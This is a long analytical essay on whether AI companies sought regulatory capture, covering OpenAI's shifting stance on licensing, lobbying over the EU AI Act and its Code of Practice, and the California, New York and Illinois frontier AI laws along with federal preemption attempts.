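People who accept that regulators know too little disagree about the remedy. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to recruit experts. Blumenthal said at the hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientists. *Law Proofing the Future* would leave most problems to courts applying existing law on fraud and injury, which no AI company wrote. The R Street Institute prefers private governance, in which standards bodies and insurers compete to vouch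 for AI systems, and argues that an overseer whose assurances prove worthless will lose business. That could work when a faulty product harms the customer who chose it, but it is less convincing for the dangers that licensing was meant to address, such as help with biological weapons, because most victims would have no say in which overseer the developer hired.

### Supporters without a stake, and accusers with one

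Many people who wanted licences had nothing to gain from protecting OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, testified alongside Altman in support of licensing. He compared it to drug regulation, in which a company must make a case that its product's benefits outweigh the harms. He was also the witness who brought up regulatory capture, warning of rules that look strict but mainly "keep out the little players". Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, also called for licences. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls in which 52% (in January 2022) and later 70% supported requiring approval before release.

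Independent support of this kind makes it harder to describe licensing as a company's invention, but it does not settle who would have profited. In Yandle's story, the churchgoers sincerely supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers still profited from them.

The accusers also had interests in the outcome. Andreessen's firm had large investments in AI companies, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing open models and stood to lose if a licence restricted them. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that Meta had 30 lobbyists working on AI in the United States and IBM had about ten. At the May hearing, IBM had argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, which would not have required developers to get a licence. The Transformer article was itself written by a self-described member of the AI safety community,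 who also had a side in the dispute. These interests don't make anyone's argument false, but a reader who distrusts OpenAI's support for licensing because of its commercial interest has the same reason to distrust Meta's opposition.

Some writers use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for the possibility that companies complain of capture in order to escape regulation altogether. The complaint works best on people who already distrust large companies. These people are the most likely to favour regulating those companies, but the complaint can persuade them to oppose a rule that would have done so. According to Transformer, Politico reported that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict rules on advanced AI, which shows that the industry included powerful opponents of regulation.

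Spending on that scale makes reverse capture plausible but does not show that it happened. A company can oppose a rule for commercial reasons and still be right that the rule would exclude competitors. To show that the charge of capture was itself a tactic, one would need the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for in cases of ordinary capture, namely that companies deliberately used the argument to avoid regulation, that it changed what lawmakers did, and that the public was worse off as a result. For the 2023 licensing debate, only the companies' interests are well documented.

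### The end of the proposal and OpenAI's change of position

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not become law, and no federal agency gained the power to license AI models. The closest measure was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results, but they did not need permission to release their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

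Company lobbying may have contributed to this outcome, but Congress often fails to legislate on technology. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by saying Congress had failed to act on social media, and Senator Dick Durbin said the Senate was designed to slow things down.

In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before the release of a powerful model would harm the American lead in AI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his support for a licensing agency two years earlier, and reported that he still wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Critics who had opposed licensing in order to frustrate OpenAI now agreed with the company on that question.

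### Whether OpenAI had wanted a barrier to entry

OpenAI's reversal counts against the simplest version of the accusation, that it supported licensing mainly to hold back competitors. It had more competitors in 2025, so that motive should have been stronger. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best American systems.

The accusation could still be true of a company that supported licensing only while it expected to benefit. An American licence would have done little to hinder DeepSeek, because no American agency could have stopped it from training models in China or publishing them there, while OpenAI would have had to wait for approval of its own releases. By Salop and Scheffman's test, a company that had expected to profit from licensing in 2023 could have decided two years later that it would lose from it.

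After OpenAI gave up on licensing, it still asked the government to exclude a rival. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, the company told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek was state-controlled and recommended a ban on its models. The security concern may have been genuine, but a ban on a named competitor's products is a more direct barrier to entry than anything Altman proposed in 2023.

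There is also evidence that Altman meant what he said. In a March 2015 blog post, months before he co-founded OpenAI and had a frontier developer to protect, he wrote that governments should regulate the development of AI more capable than people. When a senator asked him in 2023 about the dangers of a new agency, he first named the risk that it might slow American companies and let China move ahead. He gave that worry much more weight in 2025, when a new administration was hostile to AI regulation and OpenAI had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

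A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI risked little by supporting licences. They would have applied only to future models, under a law that Congress was unlikely to pass, and supporting them made the company look responsible. While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act, which was much closer to becoming law. On this reading, the testimony was mainly good publicity, and OpenAI dropped the idea once it became inconvenient. This explains the lobbying in Europe better than the other explanations do, but it does not explain the 2015 blog post. OpenAI's motives could also have been mixed, and could have changed again by 2026, when it asked for federal rules.

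No internal documents showing why OpenAI supported licensing have become public. Such documents might settle the question, as they largely did for Amazon's part in Virginia's privacy law. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the episode is not entry-barrier capture by Carpenter and Moss's standards, because the government never adopted licensing. It could still be corrosive capture, since the companies that opposed licences got the result they wanted. Proving that would require showing that a licensing law would have served the public and would probably have passed without those companies' lobbying.

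## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

In May 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI models, the European Parliament was preparing to vote on the AI Act, which OpenAI had spent a year trying to soften. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. It sets binding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Official records show some of what OpenAI asked for, so there is better evidence of its aims on the EU law than in the American licensing debate.

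### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and classed others, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, as high-risk. Anyone selling a high-risk system would have to control its risks, keep records and let people oversee it. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because a model's developer does not know whether customers will use it to write poems or to choose between job applicants. If the duties fell only on the company that chose the use, a small firm could be responsible for faults in a model it had bought from Google and could not inspect.

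In December 2022 the governments of the member states proposed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted instead for a separate set of duties for what it called foundation models. The two sides agreed on a two-tier compromise that December, after 36 hours of negotiation.

| | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
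|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any that a developer offers in the EU | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and others the Commission designates |
| Duties | Keep technical documents for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | The same duties, and also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft |
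| Open models | Exempt from the first two duties | No exemption |

Systemic risks are large-scale harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the example in Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposal. When lawmakers agreed on it, GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to exceed it, and training at that scale cost tens of millions of dollars. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

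Most small companies that adapt an existing model do not have these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### OpenAI's requests in 2022 and 2023

American technology companies were lobbying on the Act before OpenAI joined them. They had already won exemptions for some of their main AI products, according to *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

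Perrigo (2023) revealed OpenAI's own lobbying in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a Time magazine article based on Commission records obtained under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022 because they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

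OpenAI was more specific in a seven-page paper it sent to officials in September 2022. The company argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, though customers might put it to high-risk uses. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It wanted exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted to be able to make safety updates to a system without waiting for officials to reassess it.

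To support these requests, OpenAI cited its existing safety measures, which it called "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that the company boasted about its safeguards but objected to proposals to make them a legal minimum. In March 2023, OpenAI staff told officials that they could instruct ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with dangerous substances. Researchers have shown that users can sometimes bypass such refusals.

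The Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, it left out the amendment on human-like content, and it exempted systems that merely assist a human decision. OpenAI also supported the separate category for foundation models. But the Parliament still required developers of those models to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training material. In May, Altman had told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he then withdrew the threat.

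Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same main change, so the records cannot show whose lobbying persuaded lawmakers, if anyone's did. The two companies wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a high-risk use, often a customer smaller than the model's developer. Such a rule burdens the largest companies less than the firms that buy from them, so weakening one part of a law can raise small firms' costs under another.

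### The French, German and Italian paper

By the autumn of 2023, the Parliament and Spain, which chaired the governments' side of the negotiations, favoured a tiered scheme with extra duties for "high-impact" models. Testers would try to make such a model misbehave before its release, and outsiders would audit it afterwards. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to govern uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

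Two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had pressed for this position. The American companies lobbied too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet senior policymakers. In the Parliament, companies' share of members' meetings on AI rose from 56% in 2019–22 to 66% in 2023, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says the large member states supported the American companies' campaign. But France and Germany also had their own companies to promote.

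The final Act has binding duties and fines and keeps the tiers, so the three governments did not get what they had asked for. However, lawmakers gave up an important part of the autumn proposal, because the Act requires developers to test the riskiest models but does not require an outside audit. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two allied groups claimed that lobbying had largely exempted general-purpose AI from the rules. That is an exaggeration for models above the threshold but closer to the truth for those below it.

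### Mistral's case against the American giants

Former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in the spring of 2023, and it opened a lobbying office that summer. It argued that strict duties on models would favour large American companies, which could afford the staff to comply, and that Europe would lose its chance to compete with them. This fixed-cost argument appealed partly because it set a small European company against Google and Microsoft. But the remedy Mistral supported would also have freed Google and Microsoft from binding duties on their models.

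The tiered scheme was a narrower remedy. It would have put the heaviest duties on the most capable models, and the only model Mistral had released by November 2023 was much too small to qualify. Mistral still had a reason to dislike the tiers, because it hoped to build models as powerful as OpenAI's and would then face the same duties with far fewer staff. That concern is reasonable, but it does not justify exempting the leading companies.

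Mistral also had good political connections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) mentions Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser.

On 26 February 2024, about two weeks before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would offer Mistral's newest model through its cloud service and invest €15 million in the company. Some members of the Parliament felt that Mistral had misled them by presenting itself as Europe's alternative to American firms. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had joined with the large technology firms and "successfully captured the policy-making process".

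The partnership does not prove that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The investment was small, and in May 2024 the British competition authority decided that the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation. Mistral, as a young company, had ordinary commercial reasons to want Microsoft's customers and computing power. But once Microsoft was selling Mistral's models, both companies stood to gain from lighter rules for them, and Microsoft could benefit from Mistral's success even though the two still competed.

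The French government had its own reasons to support Mistral. Fortune (2025) reported that well-funded start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's only plausible competitor to OpenAI and Google. A government that wanted a national AI industry might have opposed strict rules without encouragement from Microsoft. This makes it harder to attribute the November paper to the large technology firms, though they would have benefited from it.

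### The Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties only in general terms. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to fulfil them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show this in some other way.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The Commission also held separate workshops for model developers. The Act provides for this difference in access by allowing the Commission to ask developers to take part in drawing up a code and giving other groups a supporting role. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and its allies treat the process as another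 stage in the large firms' campaign against the Act. Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports on that criticism and adds that the American government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

The most disputed change concerned human rights. Early drafts required developers of the largest models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. Birhane and colleagues cite the change as evidence that the drafters diluted the Code at each stage. The final version partly reversed it by requiring signatories to consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Signatories have more discretion over these than over the four risks they must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks,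 and harmful manipulation.

The Code is stricter than the Act about outside scrutiny. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators examine a model with systemic risk, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The Code therefore restored some of what lawmakers had given up in December 2023. If the industry had controlled the drafting, it would probably have kept this requirement out.

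Companies kept pressing for a delay while the Commission finished the text. In early July 2025, the founders of Mistral and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs signed an open letter with larger companies such as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy, the business news site BeBeez reported. They asked for a two-year pause before the Act's main duties took effect. Dozens of start-ups had published a similar request days earlier.

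Mistral then signed the Code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applied to it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also warned that it would hold back European companies that wanted to build on advanced models. Meta was then publishing its models openly, which made them harder to monitor than OpenAI's.

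Several signatories had already published safety policies much like those the Code requires, so signing may have meant few changes for them, while a competitor without such policies would have more to do. They may have signed to gain this advantage, a strategy that a former congressional staffer had described to Wei and colleagues. But the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and companies may also have signed because they expected closer scrutiny if they refused.

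### Delay for high-risk systems and enforcement for models

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, without the pause the companies had requested. The duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due a year later. In July 2026, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already had their own safety rules, the National Law Review reported.

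A practical argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Birhane and colleagues instead cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies. That figure covers all such rules, including data protection and competition law, and does not show what the companies obtained from this amendment.

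Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with the GDPR, the fixed amount weighs more on small companies, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

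### Influence on AI policy in 100 news articles

Birhane and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to catalogue the industry's methods. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and earlier research, and listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, sorted into five categories.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
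| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to companies they regulated, or owning shares in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry groups, enlisting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, retaliating against whistleblowers, bribery |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down harms, governments repeating industry's arguments |

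They then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum because they concerned capture. The other 75 came from a Google News search for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom during three periods around international AI summits (late 2023 and early 2024, spring 2024, and early 2025). The first period also included the final negotiations on the AI Act.

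The search returned 24,629 results. Birhane and colleagues kept only articles by Reuters, which an earlier comparison of news sites had rated highly for reliability. They also required the title to contain at least one term from a list that included "regulat", "summit", "OpenAI" and "Musk", which left 683 articles. They judged 181 of these relevant by title and sampled 26, 16 and 33 for the three periods.

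Two researchers labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. One researcher, for instance, had classed Mistral's partnership with the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of a government. The team removed that label and limited the category to explicit threats.

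The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The two most common categories were influence on public debate and elusion of law. Within elusion of law, the most common mechanisms were disregard for existing laws (17%) and contentious interpretations of them (14%), mostly concerning antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in the last.

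Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters ones. Six of the ten instances were in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. Four of the ten involved officials who still held a stake in a company. In 49 of the 100 articles, the researchers also found arguments that served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12%).

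These figures describe news coverage, and Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Showing that a tactic changed a law requires knowing what lawmakers would have done without it, which news articles rarely reveal. The figures also do not show how common a tactic is. Companies lobby mostly in private, so the near absence of lobbying from the Reuters articles may only mean that reporters seldom saw it. The selection of articles also affects the results, since a search for titles that name Google or OpenAI will find stories about what companies do.

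The list is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books may be breaking the law, but that does not in itself change policy. Most of the recorded arguments were against regulation, as one would expect in corrosive capture, but the list has no separate entry for companies that ask for strict rules to keep out competitors. A press summary by Birhane and colleagues goes further than their paper by describing the industry as controlling both the public narrative and regulation.

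### The anti-capitalist critique

Others doubt that less lobbying would have produced a very different law. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI Act rests on free-market liberal assumptions, which favour large companies whoever drafts the text. In their view, the law treats people as rational individuals who can look after their own interests, so it mainly covers harm to individual users, with exceptions for groups it classes as vulnerable. Companies largely regulate themselves by producing documents, and the largest can treat a fine as a minor operating cost.

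Ericson and colleagues propose other penalties, such as suspending a system, ordering its redesign or excluding its maker from public contracts. They also want limits on lobbying and on moves between government and industry. Their most ambitious proposal is to create public computing centres, publicly governed collections of data, and state-funded laboratories that would build AI outside the market. They argue that even good rules may fail without these, because private firms will still control what everyone needs to build AI.

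The general-purpose rules do not address developers' dependence on large technology firms. A developer can meet every duty in the Act and still rely on Microsoft for computing power, as Mistral partly did. Public computing centres might have helped Mistral compete without weakening anyone's safety duties.

The critique is less accurate about the Act's contents. Ericson and colleagues say the Act has no framework for assessing collective or systemic risks, but its upper tier for general-purpose models exists to do this, and the Commission can order a model's withdrawal as well as impose a fine. They also give little evidence about how particular provisions came to be written. They explain why many governments share the industry's assumptions, which may matter more than any one meeting, but they cannot show that companies caused a particular change.

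### Corrosive or entry-barrier capture

Nearly all the evidence suggests that companies wanted weaker rules. OpenAI asked in writing for fewer duties, and Mistral supported a plan with no enforceable duties. Lawmakers adopted several of OpenAI's requests and dropped the outside audit. This is evidence of intent and of part of the policy change that Carpenter and Moss require to establish capture. It is much less certain that lobbying caused the change or that the change harmed the public.

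Some of the drafts had defects. Under the amendment on human-like content, a program that wrote birthday greetings might have counted as high-risk. Requiring a lengthy assessment before every update could have delayed the repair of a dangerous fault. The Parliament's June 2023 version would have required every developer of a foundation model to assess the model's risks, however small the model, and the later threshold removed that burden from small developers. Wei and colleagues, who worry about capture, also consider industry participation important to policymaking.

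One test of whether a change was a repair or a concession is whether it went further than the defect required. An exemption for drafting job descriptions is narrow and leaves the rules on choosing applicants in place. The November paper from France, Germany and Italy went much further, because it would have removed enforceable duties from the largest developers to spare smaller ones that a threshold could have exempted. It is the best candidate for attempted corrosive capture, and the attempt mostly failed. Dropping the outside audit is harder to defend as a repair, though the Code later restored much of it for companies that signed.

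The Act's rules for general-purpose models show little sign of entry-barrier capture. The heaviest duties apply to models that only well-funded companies can train, and the incumbents had not asked for them. European start-ups such as Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build the largest models before any of the duties took effect, so compliance costs probably weren't the reason. Fear of future rules may still have discouraged some investors. Small developers of general-purpose models have to pay for documentation and a copyright policy, and nobody has yet measured how much that costs them.

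The threshold could later become a barrier for smaller companies. As computing power gets cheaper, they will be able to train models above 10²⁵ operations, and will then take on the full set of duties. The Commission can raise the threshold. If the largest developers lobbied to keep it low, that would be better evidence that they want to exclude competitors than anything they are known to have asked for during negotiations over the Act.

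## State laws on frontier AI and the campaign to override them

Congress passed nothing like the EU AI Act, so American states wrote the country's first binding rules for frontier developers. A California bill failed in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 California, New York and Illinois each had a narrower law. The companies stated their positions on these bills while the texts were changing, which makes the bills a better test of the entry-barrier theory than the licensing debate of 2023, when there was no text to support or oppose.

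### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

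Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 after companies commented on it, accepting many of the changes Anthropic had set as a condition of its support. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. Start-ups had worried about fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). Under the amended bill, a company that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model had no duties for it. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

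OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, fifteen months after its chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill, as did Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Their best argument was that the bill could hurt small firms even if it exempted them. Many small firms build on open models that larger companies publish for free, such as Meta's Llama, and Meta might stop publishing its models if it could be liable for what strangers did with them.

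Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for almost the opposite of the reason start-ups had opposed it. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A bill that met the first objection would have had a lower threshold and covered more small companies.

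### The laws that passed

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not stop a company from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

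New York's legislature had by then passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, sponsored in the state Assembly by Alex Bores. The June 2025 version prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

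Illinois restored one of the duties that California had removed. Its SB 315 was the third state law on frontier AI and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the rest of the law as largely modelled on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The state House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the safety framework and the audits become compulsory only a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

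| Bill | Who has the full duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
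| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Safety plan, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, and a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

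Under SB 1047, the maximum first fine rose with the cost of the computing power used to train a model, from $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power to $100 million for one that took $1 billion. SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for every company, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that has just crossed the law's revenue threshold and a far smaller share for Google.

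Two further California bills concern AI auditors. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that under SB 813, California will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. The bill's 2025 version would have given developers that obtained certification a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The main requirements of both bills apply to auditors rather than developers, so neither bill depends on a size threshold for AI companies.

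### Who supported what

If strict rules protect incumbents, the largest developers should have supported these bills, and supported them more strongly the stricter the text was, while newcomers should have opposed them. In the table below, a dash means that the company or group took no prominent public position of its own.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse | Supported the amended version | Praised |
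| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Endorsed | Had doubts about the 2025 bill, supported the amended version | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | – | – | – |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | – |
| Y Combinator and start-up founders | Opposed | – | – | – |
| TechNet (trade group) | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Reportedly opposed |

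SB 1047 does not fit the prediction that large developers will support regulation because it protects them from newcomers. It was the strictest of these bills for the largest developers, and the three most prominent, Google, Meta and OpenAI, fought it. Anthropic, which gave it qualified support, was much smaller than Google or Meta and newer than OpenAI. Start-ups also opposed the bill, as the theory predicts.

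OpenAI became more supportive of state bills as their requirements were weakened. In August 2025 it asked California to count companies as complying with state law if they had made equivalent commitments to the federal government or the EU. It supported the RAISE Act after the amendments. A company that wanted a barrier to entry would have had more reason to support the stricter June 2025 version.

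SB 315 fits the theory better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a law that added a duty. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, lists TechNet as an opponent but says official statements had not confirmed these positions. Anthropic also helped negotiate the amendments, which, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, delayed some duties until 2028 and made clear that the law creates no civil liability. OpenAI had earlier supported a separate Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophic harms. Both companies may simply have considered an audit affordable and lawsuits the larger threat.

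By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from the audits if the audits cost their rivals more. Those rivals could only be other companies with more than $500 million in revenue, such as Google and Meta, which can pay for an audit at least as easily. OpenAI and Anthropic might still have an advantage over these large companies for a reason other than cost, such as already having the safety policies that an auditor would look for.

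Andreessen Horowitz was the most consistent opponent. The firm owns shares in many AI start-ups and warned that SB 53 would squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies. It also owns shares in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in both small and large firms.

### Whether the thresholds spare small firms

On paper, the full duties apply to a company only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Tech Jacks Solutions names Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that SB 315 was written to reach. A serious competitor can stay below the computing threshold. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the limit.

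The revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the test does not count money from investors, so a laboratory with billions in funding and few customers would escape the heaviest duties, regardless of what it had built. California still requires a developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents.

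A firm that buys access to a covered model and builds a product on it has no duties under these laws. A small firm that fine-tunes a very large open model might have some, because California's definition counts computing power from the original training as well as from later changes. At worst the firm would fall into the lighter tier, but it might pay a lawyer to determine whether it does.

Governments have published few estimates of what compliance costs. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. That estimate concerns a different law, and an audit of a frontier developer could well cost several times as much. Training a frontier model costs orders of magnitude more. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in 2024 researchers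 at the research group Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. If compliance with all three laws cost $5 million a year, an invented and probably high figure, that would be 5% of the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion one.

The same $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million. Few companies would stop growing to avoid that cost, though one that was losing money might delay passing $500 million. The cost would be a smaller obstacle than the computing power the company needs to compete.

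Even so, the state laws are not a means of opposing the large technology firms. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want stronger regulation, argue that laws covering a few frontier developers may be necessary but leave the surrounding markets untouched. AI companies depend on cloud computing and personal data, and they reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. The large technology firms control most of these.

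### The attempts at preemption

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI plan. OpenAI replied in March by proposing that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and receive relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to regulate the development of models and the states to police harmful uses. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes warnings about competition with China from the OpenAI and Google filings, and argues that companies and politicians use the idea of a race to justify removing safety rules.

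On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. No federal safety rules would have replaced the state laws. Senators tried to save the measure by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years. On 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. State officials from both parties had opposed the moratorium, and so had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it too blunt.

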